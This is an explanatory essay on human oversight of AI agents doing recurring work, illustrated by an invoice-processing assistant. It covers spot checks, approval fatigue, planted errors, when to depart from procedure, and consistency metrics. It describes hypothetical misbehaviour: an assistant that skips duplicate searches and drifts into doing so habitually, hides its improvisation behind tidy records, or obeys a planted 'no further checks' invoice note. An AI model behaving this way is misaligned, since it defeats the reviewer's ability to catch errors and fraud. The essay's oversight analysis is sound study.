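In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong on every object of a certain kind, such as small circles, and right on everything else. In two other versions, it was wrong on 85 percent or 70 percent of those objects and still right on everything else. In all three versions, more workers made the best choice as the game went on, though the randomness made learning harder. In the last version, Marvin was wrong on 85 percent of the objects of that kind and 15 percent of the others, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50 percent throughout the game.

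The payoffs may explain part of this result. In the last version, accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the problem category earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Some workers may have understood the pattern and decided that 1 cent wasn't worth the risk. An overseer of real work can face the same choice, because the possibility of errors anywhere reduces the benefit of relying on the assistant, even where it usually does well.

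Even consistent errors take time to learn. One worker's Marvin always got small circles wrong. The worker learned to reject its advice on small red circles but kept accepting it on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds. In a weekly task, 45 rounds would take most of a year. The workers also found out immediately whether each choice was right, which the bookkeeper rarely does. Workers also did worse when the rule behind Marvin's errors was more complicated or the objects had more features to consider.

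Errors that follow a strict rule can still look random to the overseer because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, a model may use information the person can't see. A bookkeeper who looks only at suppliers and amounts can't predict when an assistant will skip the duplicate check if that depends on the length of some text. The assistant's consistency helps her only if it is based on features she can observe.

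Marvin gave recommendations and followed no procedure, so the experiment is about when an assistant errs rather than which steps it takes. People probably also learn a stable procedure more easily than a changing one, but *Beyond Accuracy* didn't test that. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on human-AI teams, notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people.

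Even people who understand how an assistant works seem to need to know when it errs. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to make spelling and grammar mistakes at a fixed rate. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the size and even the direction of the effect may not be stable. Participants couldn't have learned from the explanation which suggestions would contain the planted mistakes, and it may have made them more confident without helping them find those mistakes.

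### Predictability and trust

Lee and See argue that an overseer's trust should match what a system can do. People who trust a system too much miss its errors, and people who trust it too little do work it could have done. Trust should also be specific to each function of a system, so that someone can rely on one and check another.

Predictable faults make this easier. In the experiments Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large fault with a constant error. People could work out how to compensate for a systematic fault, and their trust could grow again. They would even rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. The bookkeeper could likewise rely on the assistant whose amounts were always 3 euros too high.

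Most of these experiments used simplified simulations of industrial plants, vehicles and similar systems. The machines had narrow functions, and operators could often see the effect of a fault on a display. An AI agent's work is more varied and its faults are often harder to see, so people may react to them differently. Lee and See also report that a system's worst behavior tends to shape how much people trust it. An assistant that occasionally does something bizarre could therefore lose more trust than its error rate justifies.

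### Limited attention and approval fatigue

The spot-check calculations assumed that the bookkeeper recognizes a fault when she sees it. Studies of people supervising agents suggest that she often won't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a test fail, and sometimes had a defect that no test revealed. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a test failed, but they often missed the other defects while remaining highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it.

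Users seem to expect this. Participants in a study by Mittal and colleagues judged the most serious types of failure to be the hardest to notice. They were rating short written scenarios, so their ratings reflect what users believe rather than what they would notice in practice, and each type had only 14 to 17 raters. A skipped search for duplicates is hard to notice because the report looks the same whether or not the assistant searched.

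Many agents ask for permission before doing something consequential, to keep a person involved. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. They argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an assistant's work get out of practice at doing it and become worse at judging it. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write smooth summaries instead of doing better work.

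These studies show that attention is scarce, but none compared a consistent agent with an inconsistent one, so they don't show how much attention variation uses up. Variation probably adds to the load, since a new order of steps gives the reviewer more to read and question. A stable routine would also let the bookkeeper approve the procedure once and then review only the departures from it. But a reviewer who sees the same request every Friday may stop reading it because it never changes.

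### Does consistency make people stop looking?

The main objection to the argument so far is that variation keeps people alert. If the assistant does everything the same way for 50 weeks, the bookkeeper won't be paying attention when it fails in week 51.

In a classic aviation study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions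 it missed.

Lee and See report that later experiments found the same thing with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent failures, so the result probably wasn't due to the original participants' inexperience or the unrealistically frequent failures. The effect also appears outside flight simulators. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI, and one described checking its work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

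The effect depended on how busy people were. When Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants only to monitor the system, the participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The bookkeeper is more like the busy participants, because she delegated the invoices so that she could do other things.

Parasuraman and colleagues held constant the share of malfunctions that the system caught. They didn't compare a system that repeats its steps with one that varies them. An assistant that processes invoices differently every week but consistently gets 95 percent of them right also has constant reliability. Its user could become just as complacent, and would have less chance of finding the fault when she did look. The experiment suggests that people look less when a system has a good, steady record. It doesn't show that varied procedures make people look more,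 and users who see only the results probably wouldn't.

Checking less often can also be reasonable. Lee and See mention the argument that people may be weighing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure, and accepting that they will miss some failures so they can get other work done. On that view, the bookkeeper who checks a reliable assistant less often is making a mistake only if she checks less than the risk justifies, for example because she hasn't noticed that the assistant now handles much larger payments.

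Even a large loss of attention might not cancel the benefit of consistency. Suppose a bored bookkeeper notices a fault in only one out of five faulty runs she checks. If every run has the fault, she needs 14 checks for a 95 percent chance of noticing it. A fully alert bookkeeper needs 59 if the fault occurs in only 5 percent of runs. But this assumes that each check gives the bored bookkeeper a new chance to notice the fault. If she misses it because she doesn't know what to look for, she will miss it every time, and may come to regard it as part of the normal procedure. The people who ran the wrong checks on the silent defects would probably not have found them by running the same checks again.

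### Planned checks and planted errors

Variation in the assistant's work is a poor way to keep people alert, because it takes up their attention at random moments and makes their checks less informative. An organisation can schedule checks instead. The bookkeeper could do one randomly chosen run by hand each month and compare her result with the assistant's. She should also check the first run after any change in the software, the instructions or the type of invoice, because a fault that affects every run is most likely to start then.

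Doing some of the work by hand can help people notice when automation fails. Lee and See describe a study in which people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. One group took over the monitoring for ten minutes and was then substantially better at catching the automation's failures than people who had left it running throughout. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar exercises to maintain people's skills, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and audits of past decisions.

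They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. In the invoice task, the software could add a fake duplicate to the drafts about once a month and block its payment even if the bookkeeper approves it. If she misses several, she may need a break, or someone else may need to take over the review.

Planted errors also help estimate how often a reviewer notices a fault that is present, which the formula for spot checks leaves out. If she notices it with probability c, and it occurs in a fraction q of runs, her chance of finding it in n checks is 1 − (1 − cq)ⁿ. If the bookkeeper catches 6 of 10 planted errors, c is roughly 0.6. She then needs 99 checks instead of 59 to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a fault that occurs in 5 percent of runs. Her 20 clean checks rule out only fault rates above about 23 percent, rather than 14 percent.

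Planting errors works only for the kinds of error somebody has thought of, and reviewers may learn to recognize the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long people spend on each review, since people who approve work at the same rate but in less time may have stopped reading it. They warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes, and that people may start trying to improve their recorded times. For example, a bookkeeper could leave a review open while she does something else.

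## When should an assistant keep to the procedure, and when should it adapt?

A bookkeeper who compares each run with the usual routine will eventually find a departure and have to decide whether the assistant was right to make it. An assistant is wrong to skip the search for earlier payments because the ledger is slow. But keeping to the procedure can also be a mistake. The agent with the $45,000 invoice followed its instructions when it should have stopped for the procurement review.

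### Reasons to repeat and reasons to change

A stable procedure makes runs easier to check and results comparable over time. Suppose the assistant flags 4 invoices in March and 12 in April. If it used the same tolerance in both months, the suppliers probably made more mistakes in April, but if it tightened the tolerance from 2 percent to 1 percent, that change alone may explain the increase.

People also expect similar cases to be treated the same way. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two. Either decision might look defensible by itself, but a customer who learns that someone else got a refund in the same circumstances has reason to complain, and the airline may face a legal claim.

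Other software may also depend on the assistant's output. If the firm's accountant imports the Friday report into a spreadsheet that reads amounts from the fourth column, inserting a useful column before the fourth will break the import or, worse, fill the spreadsheet with the wrong numbers.

An assistant may need to adapt because the facts have changed, for example if the government has raised the sales tax. The case may also be unusual, such as an invoice from a bankrupt supplier whose administrator now collects its debts. The procedure may have a flaw, or the assistant may find a better method. A better method is the weakest reason to change anything in the middle of a run, because it can wait until the bookkeeper has had time to consider it, while a new tax rate makes the old calculation wrong immediately.

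### Deciding in advance or case by case

Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance which speeds are illegal. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterward what was unreasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the judge who assesses their conduct. The cost of creating a rule arises only once, so rules do best where similar conduct occurs often.

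The bookkeeper faces this choice when she writes step 5 of the invoice routine. "Flag differences of more than 1 percent" is a rule, and "flag significant differences" is a standard. Suppose she needs W minutes to work out a good rule, and each borderline invoice then takes r minutes of her time under the rule and s minutes under the standard. The rule saves time once the number of borderline invoices, n, satisfies

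n > W / (s − r)

If W is 60, s is 5 and r is 1, the rule breaks even after 15 borderline invoices. That takes five weeks if she gets three a week, and 15 years if she gets one a year.

The cases also have to be similar, or the rule will often give the wrong answer. If it gets an extra share m of cases wrong, and each takes L minutes to sort out, the saving per invoice falls from s − r to s − r − mL. If L is 20 minutes and m is 10 percent, the saving drops from 4 minutes to 2, and the rule takes 30 invoices to recover its setup time. If m is 20 percent, the saving is zero and the rule never recovers that time.

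When a rule fits badly, a more detailed rule can be an alternative to judgment. Kaplow treats when someone decides and how detailed the decision is as separate questions. A tolerance of 1 percent may be too strict for freight charges, which often vary a little, and too loose for a €200,000 machine, where it allows a €2,000 discrepancy. The bookkeeper can instead set a tolerance of 5 percent for freight and a maximum of €100 for everything else.

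Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to act as lawmakers intended if they can easily find out in advance what the law requires. An assistant with the 1 percent rule can determine in advance what to flag, but one with the standard learns what the bookkeeper considers significant only when she complains.

An AI assistant removes only some of the work of applying a standard. It can judge a borderline invoice in seconds, but the bookkeeper still has to decide afterwards whether it judged well, as the judge does in Kaplow's analysis. As long as she remains responsible for the payments, most of the work a rule saves is hers.

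### Does the difference bear on the reason for the step?

The task varies from one Friday to the next, so the assistant needs a way to decide which differences matter. A useful test is whether a difference bears on the reason for a step. If this week's supplier has a longer name than last week's, the assistant should still search for earlier payments as usual, because the length of the name has nothing to do with the reason for searching. If the supplier's record is flagged for procurement review, the usual approval may not be enough, because the flag bears on why payments need approval.

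A difference can seem relevant when it isn't. In another example from Rabanser and colleagues, a caller gives an airline agent a booking reference without being asked, and the agent skips verifying the caller's identity. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results. But the step is meant to keep strangers out of the account, and a stranger could have guessed or stolen the reference. The test has to cover every caller who might give the same information, including dishonest ones.

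The assistant can apply the test only if it knows the reason for a step, so the bookkeeper should write the reason next to the step. If the instruction is "Search by invoice number, because suppliers sometimes change how they write their names", the assistant can work out what to do when an invoice has no number, which is to search by some other identifier that doesn't depend on the name.

Many steps have more than one reason. The bookkeeper approves payments to catch errors, but many firms also require approval so that nobody can both prepare and release a payment. An assistant that knows only the first reason might conclude that a €12 invoice that matches its order exactly needs no approval. When the assistant isn't sure it knows all the reasons for a check, it should do the check, because an unnecessary search takes only a few seconds and skipping a necessary one can cost the firm the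 value of the invoice.

An outsider may also invent a special case. Someone who wants the firm to pay a false invoice might mark it "urgent, approved by the director, no further checks needed", and an assistant that adapts to whatever it reads will treat it as an exception. The claim is a good reason to ask the director, but it doesn't justify skipping the check, which exists partly to stop people who make such claims.

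### What to hold fixed

The bookkeeper needs only some parts of a run to stay the same. Checks are worth keeping the same because a missing one often leaves no trace in the result. Approvals are worth keeping because they let a person stop an action before it happens. The report should have the same layout each week for the people and software that read it.

The order of side effects matters because some of them are hard to reverse. If the assistant drafts payments before it searches for duplicates, a duplicate may already be waiting for approval when it finds the earlier payment. A fixed order also helps when a run crashes halfway. If the assistant always finishes its checks before it drafts anything, a crash during the checks leaves no drafts to clean up. Rabanser and colleagues note that varying the order complicates rollbacks even when the final result is correct.

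Search wording and reading order can usually vary, and in Yagubyan's tests most variation in details was harmless. But reading order can matter when one case affects another. Suppose a purchase order covers 100 boxes and a supplier sends two invoices for 60 each. The first invoice the assistant reads will fit within the purchase order, and the assistant will flag the second because only 40 boxes are left. The bookkeeper should therefore set the reading order, perhaps by invoice date.

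Software can enforce some of these choices, for example by blocking the draft until the search has run. Most of the others depend on how the assistant handles a case that the procedure doesn't quite fit.

### Four ways to respond

An assistant can follow the procedure, follow it and flag a concern, ask before acting, or depart from it and report what it did. The relevance test shows whether a step needs reconsidering. The choice among the four also depends on how hard a mistake would be to undo and whether there is time to ask.

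| Response | When it fits | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | The difference has no bearing on any step | An invoice in a new currency, with an order in the same currency |
| Follow and flag | The procedure still works but could be better | A faster way to match invoices |
| Ask first | The difference matters, and a mistake would be costly or hard to undo | A supplier's changed bank details |
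| Depart and report | Following the step literally would defeat its purpose, and the departure is easy to undo | A duplicate invoice that matches its order |

In the first case, a supplier that usually bills in euros sends an invoice in dollars. If the purchase order is also in dollars, the assistant can compare them line by line, because a 1 percent difference means the same in any currency. It can also search for earlier payments by invoice number as usual. So it should follow the procedure without messaging the bookkeeper about the currency, which would only distract them.

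The answer changes if the order is in euros. Suppose the invoice is for $11,000 and the order for €10,000. At an exchange rate of $1.10 per euro, they match. At $1.08, the invoice comes to €10,185, which is 1.85 percent too much, and the assistant has to flag it. The bookkeeper never said whether to use the rate on the order date or the invoice date, so the assistant should ask. Her answer then becomes part of the procedure, and the assistant doesn't need to ask again for the next dollar invoice.

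An assistant should not switch to a faster way of matching invoices without asking when nothing about this week's invoices requires it. Suppose it could save time by comparing totals and checking individual lines only when the totals differ. It would then miss an invoice on which one line is €50 too high and another €50 too low. The assistant may not know whether the bookkeeper cares about such errors, so it should match line by line as usual and suggest the faster method in its report. If she is interested, it can use both methods for a month and show her where the results differ.

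When an invoice shows new bank details, the assistant should hold the payment, show the bookkeeper the old and new accounts side by side, and ask about the change. Criminals often impersonate a supplier and send an invoice with a new account number, and money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover. The bookkeeper should call the supplier on a number she already has, since the one on the invoice may belong to the criminal. Drafting a payment to the new account and mentioning the change in the report isn't enough, because a tired reviewer may approve the draft without reading it.

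A rough calculation shows when a question is worth the interruption. If the assistant's best guess is wrong with probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs a, it should ask when

pL > a

If an invoice is for €8,000 and there is a 2 percent chance that the new account is fraudulent, the expected loss is €160, while a phone call to check might take €10 worth of the bookkeeper's time. A poor choice of search words may cost a few cents, so it isn't worth asking her about. Unnecessary questions also add to approval fatigue, which makes her more likely to miss the question about the bank account.

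The bookkeeper's list includes a step to search for earlier payments but no instruction for what to do when the assistant finds one, as it does with the duplicate invoice. If the duplicate matches its order, an assistant that follows the list literally will find the earlier payment and still draft a second one. The only plausible reason for the search is to prevent that, so the assistant should leave the invoice out of the drafts and report both the duplicate and the gap in the list. If the assistant is mistaken, perhaps because the supplier reused an old invoice number, the bookkeeper can add the payment in a minute.

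Holding something back isn't always the safer way to depart from the procedure. A late payment may bring a penalty, and an electricity supplier may cut off the power. If the bookkeeper often can't be reached, she should decide in advance what the assistant does when she doesn't answer, and from what date it may do so.

### Lessons from emergency rules in aviation

Aviation regulations define when a pilot may break a rule and how the pilot accounts for it afterwards. The US rule 14 CFR 91.3, published in the eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from the flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration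 (FAA) requests one.

This permission applies only in an actual emergency with no time to get approval, and pilots may break only the rules that would keep them from dealing with it. An engine fire can justify landing without clearance, but not ignoring unrelated rules for the rest of the flight.

Regulators require faster reports when other people are relying on the pilot to follow instructions. A related rule, the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic controller's clearance in an emergency to notify controllers as soon as possible, without waiting for a request. Controllers direct other aircraft on the assumption that this one is where they sent it. The rule also requires a pilot who is unsure what a clearance means to ask immediately.

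Commercial operators must also explain their deviations in writing. CustomsMobile's *Emergency operations* reproduces a rule that gives operators such as charter companies ten working days to report each deviation and the reasons for it. The FAA requires airlines to report within ten days of the flight. After Hurricane Katrina, it let each airline cover all its emergency flights in a single report.

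An invoice assistant will rarely face an emergency, but it can happen. Suppose the bookkeeper has approved a payment that the bank will send at 5 p.m. At 4:55 the supplier writes that its email account has been hacked and that last week's invoice was fake. If the assistant has access to the payment system and can't reach the bookkeeper, it should suspend that payment, leave the others alone and tell her at once. If the message turns out to be false, the firm has only paid a supplier a day late.

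The comparison with a pilot is limited because a pilot has training, a licence and personal responsibility for the flight, and usually shares the danger. In the invoice task, the bookkeeper keeps the final authority. That is a reason to give the assistant narrower permission than a pilot has, covering only actions that stop or delay something and that she can reverse.

The aviation rules also suggest that a report should identify the step, what the assistant did instead and why, and what the bookkeeper can still undo. Departures that affect someone immediately need a message right away. The rest can wait for the Friday report, where they should always appear in the same place. In a week without any, the report should have the line "Departures: none" there, so that if the line is missing, she knows something is wrong with the report.

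The assistant can't report a departure it hasn't noticed, and its account of its reasons may be inaccurate. So the bookkeeper also needs the surrounding software to log the assistant's actions automatically, and she can check the assistant's report against that log.

### How exceptions turn into habits

Reports don't help much if everyone gets used to them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had seen gas damage the seals as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for no damage. They analysed the damage, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage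 look more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's procedures for reviewing risks, though the phrase is sometimes used for ordinary rule-breaking. They reported the damage and discussed it before flights. A duty to report would not have been enough, because their idea of how much damage was normal had changed.

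The invoice task could drift in the same way. One Friday the ledger is offline, so the assistant drafts the payments without searching for duplicates and says so in its report. No duplicate arrived that week, so the payments are correct and the bookkeeper doesn't object. At the next outage the assistant skips the search again and writes a shorter note. After a few more outages, it skips the search whenever the ledger is slow. The assistant uses the record of past runs to repeat the routine, and because that record now includes runs without the search, it repeats those too.

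Small changes can also add up, even if no single change counts as an exception. Suppose the bookkeeper accepts any tolerance within 0.2 percentage points of the previous week's. If the tolerance rises by 0.2 points every week, it will go from 1 percent to 3 percent in ten weeks without her objecting. She should compare each run with the procedure she approved, since last week's run may already have drifted.

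The software can store each exception with its reason and an end date, so that the assistant doesn't mistake it for the normal procedure. A note such as "Skipped the search on 6 March because the ledger was offline" gives the assistant no reason to skip the search on 13 March. The bookkeeper can also count exceptions, and if the assistant has made the same one three times, she should either change the procedure or tell the assistant to stop. Recurring exceptions sometimes show that the procedure is out of date. Kaplow's argument then supports a new rule, because the unusual case has become frequent.

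### What AI developers ask of their models

Companies that build AI models have begun to publish documents describing how the models should behave. These documents cover far more than recurring tasks, including when a model should follow instructions closely and when it should use its judgment.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its general-access Claude models, discusses the tradeoffs between clear rules and good judgment. Rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot, and the model harder to manipulate. But they often don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgment and compares Claude to experienced professionals who don't need rigid checklists. It prefers rules where errors would do serious harm, where a model's judgment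 may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Payments to changed bank details meet all three conditions, which supports a fixed rule against paying a new account before somebody has confirmed it.

Anthropic prefers judgment partly because of how training works. According to Askell and colleagues, training a model on even narrow behaviour often affects its broader understanding of itself. A model that learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. This argument is about rules that a developer trains into a model without explaining them, and it applies much less to a procedure that a bookkeeper writes down with its reasons.

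The constitution's advice on everyday requests is similar to the responses for the invoice task. Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect unstated preferences, such as continuing in the programming language the user already uses. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how the user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to do it their way. By the same reasoning, Claude could suggest a faster matching method for the invoices but should still try to use the one the user wants.

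OpenAI (2025) puts more emphasis on assumptions in the October 27 version of its Model Spec. The model should consider which actions depend on what it assumes about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It should also control side effects to limit the harm from its mistakes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. That fits the distinction between search wording, which the assistant can choose, and payments, which need more care.

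*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft that Microsoft intends to use in developing models from 2027. According to *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), the draft calls for systems that stay firmly under human control rather than act on their own. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. When the ledger is offline, an assistant built on that principle would leave the payments undrafted and tell the bookkeeper why. A model with more room for judgment might make the same decision, but she could be less sure of it beforehand.

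These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may behave differently. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. A user who needs the assistant to respond in a particular way when a bank account changes should therefore write that response into the procedure and test whether the assistant follows it.

### Instructions for colleagues and for AI

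Users also differ in how much freedom they want to give. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to describe a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The participants gave the colleague a goal and plenty of room to decide how to reach it, but gave the AI step-by-step instructions, evaluation criteria and points at which it had to stop and check in.

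They wrote such detailed instructions because they expected the AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose. One participant assumed it would "just steamroll right ahead" and wondered how to make it stop. This participant required a daily message about what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next, but also told it to explore widely. Even detailed instructions could therefore leave some choices open on purpose.

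The participants didn't want the assistant to keep to a fixed procedure forever. Their ideal assistant would question unclear goals and push back on bad requests like a good colleague, but without needing to be motivated or persuaded. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI should produce a rough draft early, do a test run of the whole task, and decide when to check in with the user.

Nobody carried out the projects, so the study shows what people believe about AI rather than how well either kind of instruction works. The projects were also open-ended, such as exploring an idea for a new product, and they gave people fewer chances to correct their instructions than a recurring task does. Still, the results suggest that a detailed procedure can be hard to interpret. Some steps may be there for a good reason, while others are there only because the writer didn't trust the AI to work them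 out, and an assistant can't tell which are which from the list alone. The bookkeeper can help by marking the steps that must never change, and she can treat the first few Fridays as test runs to find out what she forgot to write down.

### Improvisation and results

Some researchers doubt that people ever really follow procedures. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman described accounts staff who had to settle an overdue invoice with some of the paperwork missing. They pieced together what the company had ordered, received and paid for. The finished file looked orderly, but they hadn't produced it by following the prescribed steps. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued more generally that people use plans as a resource while they act, but that plans don't determine what they do. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but once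 in the water they respond to the current.

Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland made a related argument about organisations in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). They distinguish the general idea of a routine, such as "how we hire people", from each performance of it by particular people at a particular time. People always adjust a performance to the circumstances, and some adjustments change the general idea. On this view, variation helps keep a routine useful. Work depends so much on such adjustments that employees can slow it down by following every regulation exactly, as they do in work-to-rule protests.

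These findings count strongly against a procedure that allows no departures, but less against one that fixes a few checks and leaves the rest open. The staff in Suchman's study improvised to find out what the company really owed, which is also the purpose of the procedure. They could also ask one another what had happened and remember the case later. An assistant's improvisation may be visible only in a log that nobody reads. If the assistant then tidies its records, as the office staff did, the bookkeeper may approve a clean file without knowing how the assistant did the work.

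Some practitioners also object that only results matter. The software engineer Steven Sklar writes in *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) that he once saw the randomness of language models as a severe limitation. He changed his mind when he realised that a program has to give the right result but can be written in countless ways. Developers had always built working applications with very different languages and tools.

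This argument is strongest where people can test the result thoroughly and the process has no side effects of its own. If a program passes good tests, it matters little which file the AI wrote first. But with the invoices, the payments can be correct even if the AI skipped a search, and the order of steps affects what happens when a run fails. Sklar also wants some operations to stay consistent. He has AI turn repeatable operations into ordinary software tools, which other agents can call to get the same desired result each time. In the invoice task, the AI might decide which records to look at, while a tested program searches for duplicates.

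Rabanser and colleagues include consistency in their measure of reliability. In reply to such objections, they say that its value depends on how the agent is used. A fixed sequence of actions is easier to audit, but an agent that tries several paths may cope better with an unexpected obstacle or find a more efficient solution. They suggest that people who value this flexibility use the consistency of steps only for diagnosis and leave it out of the reliability score.

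They also argue that the need for reliability grows with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can easily discard a strange one, but an unattended agent's mistakes take effect immediately. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. By that reasoning, the bookkeeper can tolerate some variation while she approves every payment. If she later lets the assistant pay invoices below €500 without approval, she should first decide which checks it must complete every time and what it should do when it can't complete one.

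## How is consistency across runs measured?

Before the bookkeeper lets the assistant pay invoices below €500 without approval, she needs evidence that it completes its checks every time. The basic method is to run the same task several times from the same starting point and compare the runs. She needs separate measures for whether the runs succeeded, which steps they took, what details they used, what they cost and what their reports meant.

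### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The most common measures count successes. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For an assistant that succeeds in 90 percent of runs, pass@8 is almost exactly 1 and pass^8 is 0.43. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try eight times and keep the version that works. A bookkeeper whose assistant makes payments can't choose the best of eight, so pass^k is closer to what she needs.

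Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate both measures from n runs, of which s succeeded:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing agents, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. One of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains only successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent.

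*AgentWorld* presents this measure as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience, but ten runs are too few to estimate that chance reliably. If the true success rate is 80 percent, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 16.8 percent. The estimator gives 100 percent when all ten runs succeed, 20 percent when nine do, 2.2 percent when eight do, and zero otherwise. Over many tests the estimates average 16.8 percent, so the estimator is unbiased, but any one estimate can be far off. Estimates vary less when k, the number of successes in a row (here eight), is much smaller than n, the number of runs (here ten).

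Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, on average. An observed rate above the true one raises the estimate more than an equally large error below it lowers the estimate. With a true success rate of 80 percent and ten test runs, the estimate of pass^8 averages 28.7 percent, while the true value is 16.8 percent. They also warn that a perfect sample doesn't prove an assistant is perfectly reliable. An assistant with a success rate of 74 percent would still succeed in all ten runs in about one test out of 20, and its pass^8 is only 9 percent.

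With several tasks, the tester should estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Of the two agents described earlier that succeed 60 percent of the time, the one that always succeeds on the same tasks has a pass^8 of 0.6, while the one with a 60 percent chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.017. Raising the overall success rate to the eighth power gives 0.017 for both.

These formulas also assume that runs are independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Runs can also share a hidden cause. Suppose an assistant always succeeds when the server is quiet and succeeds 80 percent of the time when it is busy, and each condition holds on half of all days. The average success rate is 90 percent, but eight runs on the same day all succeed 58 percent of the time, rather than the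 43 percent expected if they were independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using such a gap as a warning that runs aren't independent. Spreading the runs over several days makes the dependence easier to see.

### Agreement, whether right or wrong

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency with a formula that treats steady failure like steady success:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

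Here p̂ is the share of runs of a task that succeeded, and the final score is the average over tasks. An assistant scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90 percent, it scores 0.64. Adding 1 to the score and dividing by 2 gives the probability that two runs have the same outcome, which in this case is 82 percent.

A small number of runs makes an assistant look more consistent than it is. For example, an assistant whose true success rate is 50% can't score 0 for consistency over five runs, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

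| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.2, although the correct value is 0. The score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/n on average, so the excess for this assistant falls to 0.1 with ten runs and 0.05 with 20. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable. A tester can remove the excess by instead using 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1), which is correct on average but can be negative for a single task.

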